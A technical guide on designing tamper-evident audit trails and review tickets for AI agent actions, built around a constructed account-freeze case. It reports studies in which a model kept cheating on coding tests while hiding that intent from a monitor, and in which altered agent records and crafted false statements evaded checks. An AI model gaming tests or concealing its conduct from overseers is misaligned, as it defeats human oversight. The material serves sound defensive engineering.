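According to the status page for IETF's *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, a working group adopted this draft and has since replaced it with another, draft-ietf-wimse-aims. Zhao, who worked from the September text of the replacement, also counts seven minimum fields. He points out that they include the action requested but not the arguments that set its effect. A log could therefore meet the minimum by recording "send email" without the recipient's address. Kasselman and colleagues also require firms to keep enough information to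 reconstruct an agent's behaviour afterwards, which the seven fields alone would hardly allow. The fields cover whether the agent received authorisation, but not whether the action then worked. Another Internet-Draft, IETF's *WIMSE Authorization Evidence* (2026), notes that the list of fields leaves the format of the record open, and proposes a signed record called a Permit.

*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) specifies a complete format, although the March version expired on 29 September 2026. Its eleven mandatory fields cover the agent and its software version, the session, the type and details of the action, the outcome (success, failure, timeout, denied or escalated), the time, a level of trust in the agent's identity, and links that put the records in order.

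For a tool call, Sharif's format requires the tool's name and a *hash* of the arguments, which is a short fingerprint computed from the data that changes if the data change. An auditor can use the hash to check arguments supplied by somebody else, but cannot read the arguments from it. In Sharif's example, a payment agent transfers £500. The amount is readable only in an optional field for estimated cost, and the recipient is not readable anywhere. The model's name and the rule that governed a decision are also optional, and there is no field for the person on whose behalf the agent acted.

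Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, divide the trail into four types of record: conversations with users, actions, delegations from one party to another, and changes in permissions. Their sample action record shows that an agent, acting for a named user, created an event in a calendar service, and it includes the permission and its expiry time. It omits the event's date, title and guests, and whether the request succeeded. They describe the field names as placeholders and expect the calendar service to record the result. Their record of a permission change is better, since it includes the state before and after, what triggered the change and who made it. A firm could record changes to its rules in the same way, which would give it the dated history that the analyst needed for F-1042.

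NIST's older and more settled list is control AU-3 in *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), also known as SP 800-53. It requires an audit record to establish what type of event occurred, when and where it occurred, its source, its outcome, and the identity of the people or things involved. NIST wrote it for information systems in general, so it does not mention models, configurations or the rule an agent followed. It also requires only the type of event, which is less specific than the exact action.

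| List | Arguments | State before and after | Outcome of the action | Version of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kasselman and colleagues, minimum entries (July draft) | Not required | Not required | Authorisation decision only | Not required |
| Sharif, mandatory fields (expired draft) | Hash only | Not required | Required | Optional reference to the rule |
| Kühlewind and Birkholz, sample action record (draft) | Absent | Absent | Absent; left to the service's record | Absent |
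| NIST, control AU-3 | Not named | Not named | Required | Not named |

None of the four calls for instructions for undoing the action or a link to a review ticket. The omission is understandable because they are meant to let an auditor find out what happened, but a firm that has to unfreeze an account by noon needs the instructions and the link too.

The *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (2025) is a list of security risks from an open software security project. It does not define a record format, but it addresses the most serious gap in the table. Zhao reports that, under its guidance on tool misuse, firms should log the arguments that set an action's effect. The 2026 Singapore Consensus provides a test more than a list. Its principle is that authorised parties can reconstruct and verify what an agent decided and did. A record of F-1042 without a readable account and scope would fail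 that test unless another system had kept them.

The constructed firm should combine the general fields from AU-3, the delegated authority from Kasselman and colleagues, and the version numbers from Sharif, then write its own list of arguments for each function the agent can call. No general standard can supply this list because only the firm knows, for example, that its freeze function takes a scope.

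### The AI's stated reasons

Many agents write out their reasoning before they act, and most will explain their actions if asked. This text is worth keeping in the record, but it is much weaker evidence than the other fields, even though it is the only part that reads like an answer to "why?".

In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga, Gao and colleagues (2025) describe an OpenAI experiment in which they trained a model on coding tasks where it could cheat, for example by making the tests pass without solving the problem. A second model read the first one's written reasoning, and the researchers penalised the first model when its reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. With enough of this training, the model kept cheating but hid its intention. Baker and colleagues therefore advise against putting strong training pressure on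 a model's written reasoning.

This single study of coding tasks at one company shows that reasoning can look cleaner without the conduct behind it improving to match. It does not show how often a fraud agent's reasoning leaves out something important. A firm that buys a model usually cannot check whether something similar happened in training. So the analyst learns very little if the reasoning for F-1042 contains nothing suspicious. He learns much more from an admission such as "the phone check failed, so I will assume the phone is new", and should then look at every other freeze from that night.

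The agent's stated reason also gives the analyst something specific to check against the rest of the record. Suppose the agent writes that it froze the account because payee P-448 had appeared in earlier thefts. If the inputs don't mention the payee's history and the log shows no request for it, the agent had no recorded basis for that statement.

The record should show whether the model wrote its reasons before or after the action. If an analyst asks for an explanation afterwards, the agent writes a new one when it can already see the outcome. By contrast, if the rule is to freeze accounts with a fraud score above 0.9, an account's score of 0.94 and the threshold are inputs to the decision, and an engineer who has kept the model and the data may be able to recompute the score.

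Sharif's format includes an optional hash of the reasoning. If the text of the reasoning was also kept, reviewers can use the hash to check whether anyone has edited it since, but not whether the reasoning was honest.

### Personal data inside the record

An agent's inputs and reasoning can contain a surprising amount about a customer. The constructed record of F-1042 avoids most of this by identifying the customer, the builder and the phone by the references A-7731, P-448 and D-206. The names are in the firm's other systems, where the analyst can look them up but most other people can't. The references are still personal data, because the firm can connect them to a person, but a thief who stole only the audit trail would learn much less.

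The drafts go further. Sharif bars raw inputs and outputs from audit records, and requires firms that want to keep them for debugging to use a separate system with its own access controls. Kühlewind and Birkholz recommend referring to a tool call's output by its hash, and encrypting the output for a particular auditor if the record has to include it. For access tokens, which let software use a service, Kasselman and colleagues recommend logging an identifier or a hash, because an attacker who finds a working token in a log file may be able to use it.

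Hashes are useless for reconstruction once the original is gone, and they can be easy to reverse when there are few possible values. An eight-digit account number has 100 million possibilities, and an ordinary computer can hash all of them within minutes and look for the match. A firm can prevent this by mixing a secret key into the calculation and storing the key elsewhere. Sharif accepts that a record may contain personal data even in hashed form.

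The record should usually keep the arguments that determine an action's effect in readable form, with references in place of names. These arguments are short, and most of the rules about the action can't be checked without them. An entry such as "Scope: all outgoing payments" also reveals little about anyone. Long material that a reviewer rarely needs, such as the body of an email or a full transaction history, is better recorded as a hash, with the original kept under tighter access control and for a shorter time.

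The firm sometimes has to delete data it has already recorded, for example after a valid erasure request under the GDPR. Sharif's method replaces the record with a "tombstone" that keeps the identifier, time and type of action, and adds the date and reason for the deletion. It deletes everything else about the action, including what an auditor would need to decide whether the action followed the rules. The tombstone's outcome field is also set to "success" however the original action ended, so anyone counting outcomes could mistake a failed freeze for a successful one.

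Redacting individual fields does less damage than deleting the whole record. The firm can delete a payee's name that the agent copied into its reasoning and keep the scope, the rule version and the outcome. It should mark the gap with a date and a reason, so that a reader does not mistake a deleted value for one the software never recorded. Kühlewind and Birkholz likewise consider it worth recording when evidence about the system that produced a record is missing. The right to erasure has exceptions, including for legal obligations and legal claims, so the firm's lawyers should see an erasure request before anyone deletes part of the record of a disputed freeze.

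Access can be limited to what each person's work requires. The analyst on F-1042 needs to see the transfers, but an engineer looking for missing records needs only identifiers, times and outcomes. Kühlewind and Birkholz warn that a correlation identifier shared across several services lets those services follow a user's activity from one to another. They suggest using a different identifier for each service when the services don't need to match their records. The example firm could use F-1042 in its own systems, give an outside identity-checking company a different number, and keep a private table linking the two.

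Nobody has yet established how much a firm can remove from a record before the record stops being useful. Nian and colleagues list selective recording, redaction and restricted disclosure as plausible methods, but say they have not shown which of them preserve enough detail for an audit. A firm can run its own small test by redacting fifty closed cases, giving them to analysts who did not work on them, and counting how often the analysts reach the original verdict.

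## Who writes the record and how it is protected

The record of freeze F-1042 is only as reliable as the software that wrote it. A program can crash before it writes an entry, leave something out or write something false, and someone with access to the storage can alter the entry later. Writing entries in the right order limits the damage from crashes, and hashes and signatures expose later changes, but neither helps much if the entry was false or missing from the start. An auditor needs a separate record from another system to detect those errors.

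### Four places to write the record

An automated action can leave an entry in up to four places. For F-1042, the system acted upon is the firm's account system.

| Writer | What it can record | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Its plan and its stated reasons | Whether the action took effect, beyond what the harness tells it |
| Harness | The model's input and output, each tool call, retries, and the result that came back | Actions that bypass it; what changed inside the other system |
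| Gateway | The exact request, the rule it checked, and whether it allowed or refused the call | The agent's reasons; requests that take another route |
| System acted upon | The change itself and the state before and after, whoever caused it | Refused requests; the agent's reasons |

The agent's own account is the weakest of these records. In the first version of their draft, Kühlewind and Birkholz accept that an agent's record of its own actions can be useful data, but not evidence that would settle a dispute with an outsider. They want the service that receives a request to record it as it arrived, whatever the agent says it sent.

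The harness can record more of the agent's work than any other component, but it may not capture everything a tool call does. If a coding agent runs a script that deletes a thousand files, the harness may log only the command that ran the script.

A gateway has the best record of what the agent asked for and whether the rules allowed it, while the account system has the best record of what happened. If an engineer left an old password in a file and the agent used it to freeze an account directly, the freeze would appear in the account system's record but not the gateway's. The account system's record could identify the agent only if the agent had its own login, so the firm should never let an agent share a login with staff or other software.

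The gateway and the account system can each serve as a *second writer*, a system outside the agent and its harness that keeps its own record of the same actions. A second writer must store its record where the harness cannot change it. A gateway that runs as part of the harness, with the same password to the same database, adds little protection. For the constructed firm, it makes sense to take the request and the authority from the gateway's record, the change from the account system's, and the retries and stated reasons from the harness's.

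Aegis, the gateway program that Nian and colleagues built, added little delay, with a median of 8.3 milliseconds, a 95th percentile of 14.7 and a 99th percentile of 23.1. False alarms could be a bigger problem. The program blocked all 48 of the researchers' prepared attacks but wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. That is only six calls, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 0.5% to 2.6%. At 1.2%, a similar gateway would wrongly flag about 120 of the constructed firm's 10,000 monthly freezes if all of them were legitimate, which would be a nuisance. But the harmless calls in the test were operations such as database queries and file reads, so the rate for freezes could be quite different. The researchers acknowledge that independent replication would strengthen their case.

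*Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (Sterling, 2026) extends the idea of a gateway to a design in which agents can only propose changes. A single gate checks each proposal against a list of rules, and only this gate can change the system's state or write to the log. Every decision produces exactly one log entry, and the entry for a refusal includes the rule that the proposal would have broken. Sterling proves these properties for a mathematical model of the design, but warns that real software has bugs and recommends another layer of monitoring around it.

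The guarantee covers only state that the gate itself controls. In the hypothetical firm, the gateway records the freeze but a separate account system carries it out, so a crash between the two steps can leave the firm with a log entry or a freeze but not both.

### Writing the intention before the action

The firm can make such crashes visible by having the gateway write one entry before each action and another after it. Databases use a similar method, called write-ahead logging, to recover from power cuts. The steps for F-1042 are as follows.

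1. The gateway checks the request and stores an *intention entry* with the identifier F-1042, the account, the scope and the version of the rule. It waits until the storage system confirms that the entry is safely on disk.
2. The gateway forwards the call to the account system, with the identifier attached.
3. The account system applies the freeze and replies.
4. The gateway stores an *outcome entry*, "applied", under the same identifier.
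5. Once a minute, a separate program looks for intentions that are more than 30 seconds old and have no outcome. It adds an entry marking each one "unknown" and asks the account system what happened. If the account system has no clear answer, the program opens a ticket for a person to investigate.

If the gateway crashes before step 1 is complete, there is no freeze. If it crashes between steps 1 and 2, the trail records the intention to freeze the account, but the account is still open. If it crashes between steps 3 and 4, the trail looks the same but the customer is locked out, so the program has to check the account system to tell these two cases apart. The program should run on a different machine from the gateway so that one crash does not stop both.

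If the gateway wrote its only entry after the action, a crash between the two would leave an account frozen with no trace of the freeze in the gateway's log, and nobody would know to look for it until the customer called.

When the outcome is unknown, it is also tempting to send the request again. Freezing an account twice is harmless, but repeating a payment request might pay the builder twice. The account system should therefore store the identifiers of requests it has handled and return the original result if a request is repeated.

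The method adds a write and a wait for the disk. Nian and colleagues measured the time taken to extract the request, make a network round trip, classify the call and check the rules. They do not mention waiting for the record to reach permanent storage, so the full sequence may take somewhat longer than 8.3 milliseconds. Refused calls need only one entry because there is no later outcome to wait for.

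### When the record cannot be written

Suppose the log storage fails at 02:13, a minute before the agent asks for freeze F-1042. The gateway can refuse the freeze, and a thief may then empty the account, or it can allow the freeze and leave a customer locked out with no intention entry to show why. Attackers could exploit either policy. If actions stop whenever logging fails, a thief can disable the fraud agent by overloading the log. If actions continue, someone who has taken control of the agent can break the log and then act unrecorded.

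The best choice depends on the action. At the constructed firm, lifting a freeze, closing an account and changing the agent's threshold already wait for a person's approval, so they can usually wait for the log as well. A freeze on a suspected theft can't wait, so when the main storage is unavailable, the gateway should write the entry to a local disk, alert an engineer, and copy the entry across later. If the local disk fails too, the gateway could allow only the low-risk kind of freeze, which the customer can lift in the app. The firm could still rebuild part of the record from the account system's own entry.

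Local storage needs care. In September 2024, Microsoft lost part of its cloud customers' security logs. According to Microsoft's preliminary review, quoted in Help Net Security's *Microsoft lost some customers’ cloud security logs*, the problem began at 23:00 UTC on 2 September. The programs that collected log data on Microsoft's machines were still collecting it, but some had stopped uploading it.

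Digitpatrox's *Microsoft warns it lost some customer’s security logs for a month* quotes the review's explanation at greater length. A change meant to fix a limit in the logging service had caused a deadlock, in which parts of a program wait for each other indefinitely. Data built up in a local store of fixed size. When that store filled before anyone restarted the program, new entries overwrote the oldest, which Microsoft could not recover.

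The gaps affected sign-in logs for Microsoft Entra, which manages user accounts, and security data in Sentinel, which customers use to detect attacks. The services stayed up, so there was no outage to alert customers. Microsoft noticed the problem on 5 September but took another two weeks to introduce a partial workaround, periodically restarting the affected programs. The gaps continued until 3 October for some services.

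Microsoft then rolled back the change that had caused the deadlock. According to Petri's *Microsoft Loses Over Two Weeks of Security Logs for Cloud Services*, the company also updated the collecting program and planned to monitor the health of its logging, close gaps in its end-to-end tests and move critical services to a central logging system. A Microsoft vice president said the company had told all affected customers, but Cybersecurity Dive reported that the security researcher Kevin Beaumont knew of two that had not been told. The listing in cloudscout.one's *Partially incomplete log data due to monitoring agent issue* (2024) shows that only customers' administrators can open the notice of the final review. The public account is therefore based largely on the preliminary version.

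To avoid the same loss, the constructed firm's gateway should raise an alarm when its local disk is nearly full and treat the disk as failed, leaving the old entries unchanged. A week of records takes less than 50 megabytes, so the firm can easily provide enough space.

The firm also needs to notice when entries stop arriving. A gap of several hours would be suspicious even at night. If the gateway writes a short "still running" entry every minute, an engineer can tell a quiet night from a broken log.

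### Detecting changes to stored entries

The firm has to protect stored entries from people with a reason to change them, including its own staff. For example, the manager who approved the freeze rule might want F-1042 to look less like a mistake. Nian and colleagues rank protection on a four-level scale. The last column of the table adds what someone who controls the storage could still do.

| Level | Protection | Remaining weakness |
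|---|---|---|
| 0: none | No way to verify entries | Anyone with write access can change or delete them unnoticed |
| 1: append-only | The storage accepts new entries but does not allow deletion or reordering | An administrator who gets around the storage rules leaves no sign in the entries themselves |
| 2: hash-chained | Each entry contains a hash of the one before | Someone can change an entry and recompute every later hash |
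| 3: signed | The writer signs entries or batches with a secret key | Whoever has the key can sign a false history |

In a *hash chain*, the software computes each entry's hash from its content together with the previous entry's hash. If H is the hash function, the hash of entry *n* is

h(n) = H(content of entry n, h(n−1)).

This is a chain of three entries about F-1042, with invented hashes cut to four characters:

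| Entry | Content | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Intention: freeze A-7731, all outgoing payments | none | 3f9a |
| 2 | Outcome: applied | 3f9a | b27c |
| 3 | Review: freeze mistaken, lifted | b27c | 81d0 |

Suppose the manager changes the scope in entry 1 to "transfers to new payees only", which would make the mistake look less serious. The hash of entry 1 becomes e604, but entry 2 still contains the old hash, 3f9a. A program that checks the chain finds the mismatch.

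If the manager can rewrite the whole file, he can also put e604 into entry 2, recompute its hash, and do the same for entry 3. An ordinary computer can do this for a month of entries in well under a second, and the new chain will verify. Deleting the last entry is easier, because entries 1 and 2 form a valid chain by themselves.

The remedy is a *checkpoint*, a copy of the latest hash held by another party. If the firm's outside auditor received 81d0 on Tuesday, a rewritten chain would end in a different hash and a shortened one would not contain 81d0. Entries written since the last checkpoint could still be changed or removed without detection, so an hourly checkpoint would leave about 14 freezes at risk.

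The writer of an entry computes a *digital signature* with a secret key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key, so an outsider can verify the entry without access to the firm's systems. A manager without the secret key could not produce a valid signature for an entry he altered. A separate signing service should hold the key, because a compromised harness that had the key could sign anything. Signatures do not replace checkpoints, since a firm that controls its own key can alter the record and sign it again.

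Kühlewind and Birkholz describe a more formal kind of checkpoint called a *transparency log*. An outside service adds a signed record to a list that can only grow, and issues a receipt. The firm can no longer deny that the record existed with that content, and the service cannot show different auditors different histories. They also describe *attestation*, evidence of what software produced a record and how it was configured at the time.

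Hash chains complicate the deletion of personal data, because erasing a payee's name from an entry changes the entry's hash. The firm can avoid this by storing personal details separately and including only a keyed hash of them in the chain. It can then erase the details and leave the chain intact.

Aegis signs its records and links them in a hash chain, which puts it at level 3. Nian and colleagues found tamper-evident or cryptographically protected records in only two of the approaches they surveyed. Many systems could therefore improve a good deal with modest effort.

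### The Hearsay study

Even level 3 shows only that nobody has changed an entry since the software wrote it, not that the entry was true or that the trail is complete. The section on checking another organisation's claims covers a formal proof of this gap. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested the problem on coding agents. Its title refers to the courtroom rule that a party's account of its own conduct does not prove that conduct.

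The researchers added a hash chain to the records of aider, an open-source coding agent, and modified the agent to write false records as it ran. In 14 runs, aider left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The hash chain verified in all 28 runs, as it should have, because the records had not changed since aider wrote them.

Dai and colleagues also examined the source code of sixteen agent frameworks for a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. None kept one, though three kept an append-only log written by the framework itself, one of them with a checksum. A language model made these judgements and had to cite a file and line for each. A model from another company agreed on fifteen of the sixteen and gave the last one partial credit, but the human annotators did not check this property. The result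 applies to the frameworks as supplied, and a firm can still put its own gateway in front of any of them.

Records can also be incomplete without anyone tampering with the software. SWE-agent, a widely used research harness, accepts only one tool call per turn. If the model sends more than one, SWE-agent rejects the whole reply and prompts the model for a single call, but saves neither the reply nor the rejection. For this or one other reason, it lost replies in 19 of its 28 runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.5. A fraud agent with the same fault might try to freeze three accounts and, after the rejection, freeze only one. Its record would look complete, but the analyst could not find out that the agent had tried to freeze the other two.

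Dai and colleagues found that 33 of 365 unaltered records from five harnesses would mislead a reader. Nearly all 33 came from SWE-agent, so the fault may be uncommon in other harnesses, but a reader cannot detect it from an affected record alone.

Reading a record carefully is a poor substitute for checking it against a second account. The researchers took 115 records and removed, changed or added one item in each. They then asked three language models and a panel of people to read the copies one at a time and say which had been altered.

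| Reader | Altered copies called altered | Clean originals called altered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| People, majority of three | 37% | 10% |

Gemini found the most alterations, but mainly because it tended to flag any record as altered. Claude did best overall and still missed half. The researchers had revised the alterations until a strong model could not pick out the altered copy even with both versions side by side, so clumsier ones would probably be easier to spot. A missing reply was harder to detect than an invented sentence. When the researchers asked directly whether each aider record was faithful, Claude and DeepSeek did no better than chance on records with a missing reply.

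The records still helped the three models, which correctly named the fault the agent had worked on in 74% to 91% of runs, compared with 17% or less when they saw only the final code. But the models overestimated how well the evidence supported their answers. Their estimates of the share of their quotations that rested on something other than the agent's own words were 18 to 55 percentage points too high. An analyst who asks a language model to summarise the record of F-1042 should therefore check for himself which system wrote each entry the summary relies on.

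### Comparing the harness with a second writer

The researchers then kept a second record outside the harness, a ledger of every message between the harness and the model, every process the agent started and every file it changed. A program compared the ledger with the harness's record. An item that appears only in the ledger is missing from the harness's record, and one that appears only in the harness's record is false or altered.

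In the strictest test, Dai and colleagues fixed all the comparison rules before the runs. The comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records. It reported discrepancies in 15 of the clean records, but these were real, because SWE-agent had dropped replies.

In an earlier test, the comparison caught 109 of 115 alterations, but with the exemptions the researchers had named beforehand, it also flagged 37 of 115 clean records. Most of these false alarms came from the final output of a run, which the harness never sends back to the model. With further exemptions, the comparison flagged only one clean record. A firm that builds such a comparison should expect some weeks of false alarms while it learns what its harness normally writes.

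The researchers also tried to defeat the comparison by giving a language model the rules and the ledger and asking it to insert false statements that would pass. It failed in all 65 attempts with newly written text but succeeded in all 35 attempts when it repeated a genuine sentence from elsewhere in the record. A one-line fix lets each sentence in the ledger account for only one sentence in the record. This stopped 50 further attempts but caused two false alarms on 21 clean records from another harness.

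In another test, a modified harness changed a failed software test result to a pass before it reached either the model or the record, so the ledger's copy of the messages also contained the false result. The comparison still caught all 11 cases in which there was a failure to hide, because the ledger also contained the exit code, the number a program returns to indicate success or failure. The constructed firm therefore has a good reason to record the freeze in the account system as well as at the gateway. If a faulty harness reported to the agent that a failed freeze had succeeded, a log of the messages alone would repeat the error.

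The approach depends on an honest operator, because a firm that controls both records can change both to match. Dai and colleagues partly addressed this by comparing the ledger with the model provider's stored copies of 708 calls, all of which matched byte for byte. Where a provider keeps such copies, the firm cannot edit them, so they offer an independent check, though only on what passed between the harness and the model.

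The study was also limited to one operator, five harnesses and fourteen coding tasks of at most seven minutes each, and its strictest test used only three of the harnesses. The researchers made the alterations themselves, one per record. The ledger can verify the exit code of a run's final tool output but not its content, and the comparison does not cover prompts that the harness writes. Nobody has tested the method on an agent that freezes accounts. Freezes may be easier to compare than coding sessions, because each freeze has an identifier and changes a single account, but a payments firm also has actions that run for days or pass through other companies.

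### Entries missing from commercial audit logs

Audit logs in commercial AI products have had similar gaps. Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that can read and summarise a company's files, and Microsoft's audit log is supposed to show which files it used. On 4 July 2025, a researcher at the security company Pistachio noticed that Copilot sometimes returned a file's contents without the log showing that it had opened the file. Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* explains that a user could cause this with a simple request about how Copilot should present its answer. It could also happen by accident, which is how the researcher found it. An employee could therefore have read confidential files before leaving for a competitor and left no record of it in the log.

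Reading a file does not change it, so this is not an automated action in the strict sense, but the logging failure is the same. The audit log records Copilot's use of a file as a Copilot interaction, not as ordinary file access by the user, so when the Copilot entry left the file out, an administrator had no obvious second entry to compare it with. A hash chain over the log would still have passed verification despite the omission.

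Microsoft rated the problem "important" and told Pistachio that a full fix would be in place on 17 August. It did not assign a CVE, the public identifier for a known software vulnerability, and told Pistachio it had no plans to notify customers. One reason it gave was that the fix would reach customers automatically, so they did not need to do anything. That is true for future log entries, but a company that relied on its logs in a lawsuit or investigation would want to know that older entries might be incomplete. Pistachio later learned that the chief technology officer of another security company, Zenity, had disclosed the same problem a year earlier.

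An independent retest shows that the fix worked, at least for the case tested. In *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025), Office 365 for IT Pros repeated the kind of request that had caused the gap, and the new audit record listed the files Copilot had consulted.

Microsoft's Copilot Studio, a related product that companies use to build their own agents, had a different gap. Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) reports that from at least 29 August to 25 September 2025, the audit log omitted four administrative changes that Microsoft's documentation listed as logged: changing an agent's login requirements, changing its conversation logging, sharing it and publishing it. Someone with editing rights could have opened an agent to anonymous users, switched off its conversation log and extracted its data without leaving the security team a record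 of the changes or the conversations.

Microsoft fixed all four in October, but in November Datadog found that two had become unreliable again. In March 2026, Microsoft's engineers said they could not reproduce the fault.

Customers can cause gaps too. *What Your M365 Logs Are Not Telling You* (2026), from the security training organisation SANS, warns that Copilot audit activity can disappear from a company's monitoring if one subscription setting is missing, and that nothing in the remaining data reveals the loss.

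Datadog found the Copilot Studio gap by creating an agent, performing the actions on Microsoft's list, waiting 24 hours and searching the log for each one. The constructed firm could run the same test on a dummy account after every software update, with one freeze of each kind, one failed request and one refusal. It should also repeat the test periodically when nothing has changed, because two of the entries Datadog had seen working in October were missing again a month later.

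## Creating the review ticket as the action runs

An analyst can lift a mistaken freeze the same morning only if a ticket reaches the fraud team soon after the freeze. In the simplest design, the gateway freezes the account, writes the record and then creates a ticket in the ticketing software. If the gateway crashes just before that last step, the customer stays locked out and nobody is assigned to review the freeze. Creating the ticket first is no better, because a crash could then leave an analyst with a ticket for a freeze that never happened.

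Engineers call this the *dual write* problem. One operation has to change two separate systems, and either change can fail without the other. The Amazon Web Services guide *Transactional outbox pattern* gives the example of a flight service that saves a booking and then notifies a payment service. If the flight service crashes after saving, the notification may never go out. If the notification goes out but the database cancels the booking, the payment service may still charge for the flight.

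### Storing the ticket request with the record

The usual remedy depends on database *transactions*, which are groups of changes that a database makes either all together or not at all. In Richardson's *Pattern: Transactional outbox*, a service saves each outgoing message to a table called the *outbox* in its own database, in the same transaction as the change the message is about. A separate process sends the message later.

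In the hypothetical payments firm, the message is a note that a ticket is due. The gateway already stores an intention entry before each freeze, so it can store the note at the same time. The steps for F-1042 are as follows.

1. The gateway checks the request and looks up how the firm reviews this kind of action. F-1042 stops all outgoing payments, so it needs a ticket.
2. In one transaction, the gateway stores the intention entry and a note that the fraud team must review F-1042 by noon.
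3. The gateway forwards the freeze to the account system and stores the outcome entry when the reply arrives.
4. A separate program, the *worker*, looks in the outbox every few seconds and asks the ticketing software to open a ticket for each note it finds.
5. The ticketing software replies with the number R-2210. The worker adds an entry with this number to the record of F-1042 and marks the note as done.

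The freeze does not have to wait for the ticketing software, which may be slow or down. The gateway only has to store one more row in a transaction it had to make anyway. If the main database is down and the gateway falls back on its local disk, it should write the intention and the note there as a single entry, so that one cannot be saved without the other.

In the sample code from AWS, the worker deletes each note once it has sent the message. An audit trail is a good reason to keep the notes for a few weeks, so that an engineer looking into a late ticket can see when the worker tried to send the message and what reply it got.

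Richardson warns that a developer can forget to write the message. The firm can prevent this by making the review decision a required field, so that the database rejects any intention entry without it. For low-risk freezes, the gateway can also pick the 5% sample at this point. It hashes the freeze's identifier with a secret key and selects the freeze if the result falls in the lowest 5% of possible values. The agent cannot predict the result without the key, and an auditor with the key can later recompute which freezes the gateway should have picked.

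The outbox ensures that every intention has a note, but the firm still needs the outcome entries to establish whether the freeze went through. AWS also describes *change data capture*, in which a database publishes each change and a worker reads the stream. If the account system's database supports this, the firm could use it as a second trigger for tickets. It would catch a freeze that bypassed the gateway, but its ticket would lack the rule and the evidence.

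### Retrying without opening duplicates

If the connection drops after the worker asks for a ticket but before the reply arrives, the worker can't tell whether the ticketing software opened one. AWS's *REL04-BP04 Make mutating operations idempotent* notes that it is fairly easy to perform an action at most once, by asking a single time, or at least once, by asking until a confirmation arrives, but harder to perform it exactly once. If the firm has to choose between the two easy options, it should keep asking, because a duplicate ticket wastes a few minutes of an analyst's time while a missing one can leave a customer locked out.

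With an *idempotency key*, the worker can keep asking and still end up with one ticket. An operation is idempotent if performing it several times has the same effect as performing it once. The key is a unique value that the sender attaches to a request and repeats on every retry, so that the receiver can recognise the retry. Jena and Dalal (2025), in *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field*, set out how a receiver should respond. Their Internet-Draft expired in April 2026, but it lists payment companies, including Stripe and Adyen, that already use a header of that name. Applied to the constructed example, the rules would work like this:

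| Request with the key "review-F-1042" | Response from the ticketing software |
|---|---|
| First request | Opens a ticket and returns its number, R-2210 |
| Repeat after the first has finished | Returns R-2210 again and opens nothing |
| Repeat while the first is still running | Reports a conflict, so the worker waits and tries again |
| Same key with different content | Rejects the request as an error |

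If the worker writes its first request before the outcome of the freeze is known and its second afterwards, the ticketing software will reject the second because its content differs from the first. The worker should therefore save the exact text of the first request, resend it unchanged, and add the outcome later as an update to the ticket.

The key should come from the action's identifier. AWS advises against using the time as a key, because clocks differ and two programs can use the same time. A key built from F-1042 also lets an auditor match the request to the freeze, and Google's *Request identification* lists auditing among the uses of such identifiers. Receivers may delete old keys to save space. If the ticketing software deleted keys after a day, a retry on the second day would open a duplicate ticket. The worker should therefore search for an existing ticket that mentions F-1042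 before any late retry.

### The sweep for missing tickets

An outbox can still fail, for example if an engineer installs a new version of the gateway that sets the review decision to "none" for every freeze. The firm therefore needs a *sweep*, a program that runs about every fifteen minutes, finds actions that should have a ticket but still have no ticket number after ten minutes, and has the worker open one for each. The sweep has to use the facts of each action, such as the scope of the freeze, to determine whether it needs a ticket. If it relied on the notes in the outbox, it would miss every freeze for which the gateway failed to store one.

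A failure at Anthropic had a similar cause. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a setting meant for internal use switched off both the blocking and the logging of flagged chats. Flagged traffic was "not recorded or propagated to any review mechanisms". To find it, Anthropic had to scan the raw transcripts with Claude Sonnet 5, which marked 1,197 as high risk, 757 of them from the company's own teams. These were chats, not automated actions, but a search only for unanswered flags would have found nothing in either case.

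The sweep should also check in the other direction that ticket R-2210 exists, concerns F-1042, and is the only ticket that does. The system should alert an engineer if an hour passes without a completed sweep.

### F-1042 through four failures

In the first case, the gateway stores the intention and the note at 02:14 but crashes before it forwards the freeze request. The worker runs on another machine, so it opens R-2210 anyway. Within two minutes, the program that checks unfinished intentions finds that the account is still open and adds the outcome "not applied". This ticket can't wait until noon, because if the transfers are theft, the thief can continue making them. The update should raise the ticket's severity and telephone whoever is on call.

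If the gateway crashes after the freeze but before it stores the outcome, the ticket still opens as usual, because the note was written before the freeze. The checking program fills in the outcome a minute or two late, and that late entry is the only trace of the crash by the time the analyst starts work.

The ticketing software might also be down, say from 02:00 to 05:00. The freeze goes ahead and the note waits in the outbox. The worker retries after ten seconds, then twenty, then forty, doubling the wait to a maximum of five minutes, to avoid flooding the software when it comes back. At 2,400 tickets a month, about ten notes would be waiting by 05:00. The deadline for R-2210 is still noon, because it runs from when the freeze happened, not when the ticket opened. An alarm should go off once the oldest note is an hour old, and if the outage lasts into the working day, the fraud team can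 work from a list of the notes.

A repeated request can come from the harness as well as from the worker. Suppose the harness times out waiting for a reply and sends the same tool call again. If the gateway treated it as new, the firm would have two records and two tickets for one freeze. The harness should therefore attach a key of its own to each tool call, so that the gateway can recognise the repeat and return the result of F-1042. If the model instead requests the freeze again after receiving an error, that is a new tool call and should get its own record, even though the account is already frozen.

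### What the ticket contains

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* and the other guidance on reviewing agents mostly concern approval before an action, but much of it also applies to tickets for completed actions. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), which covers agents that run computer networks, describes giving the reviewer a compact bundle instead of a chat transcript. The bundle contains the proposed change, its preconditions, the required checks, a staged rollout plan, the conditions for rolling back, and pointers to the evidence. A ticket for a completed action needs to replace the rollout plan with how long the reviewer has before the damage becomes hard to repair.

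| Field | Constructed ticket R-2210 |
|---|---|
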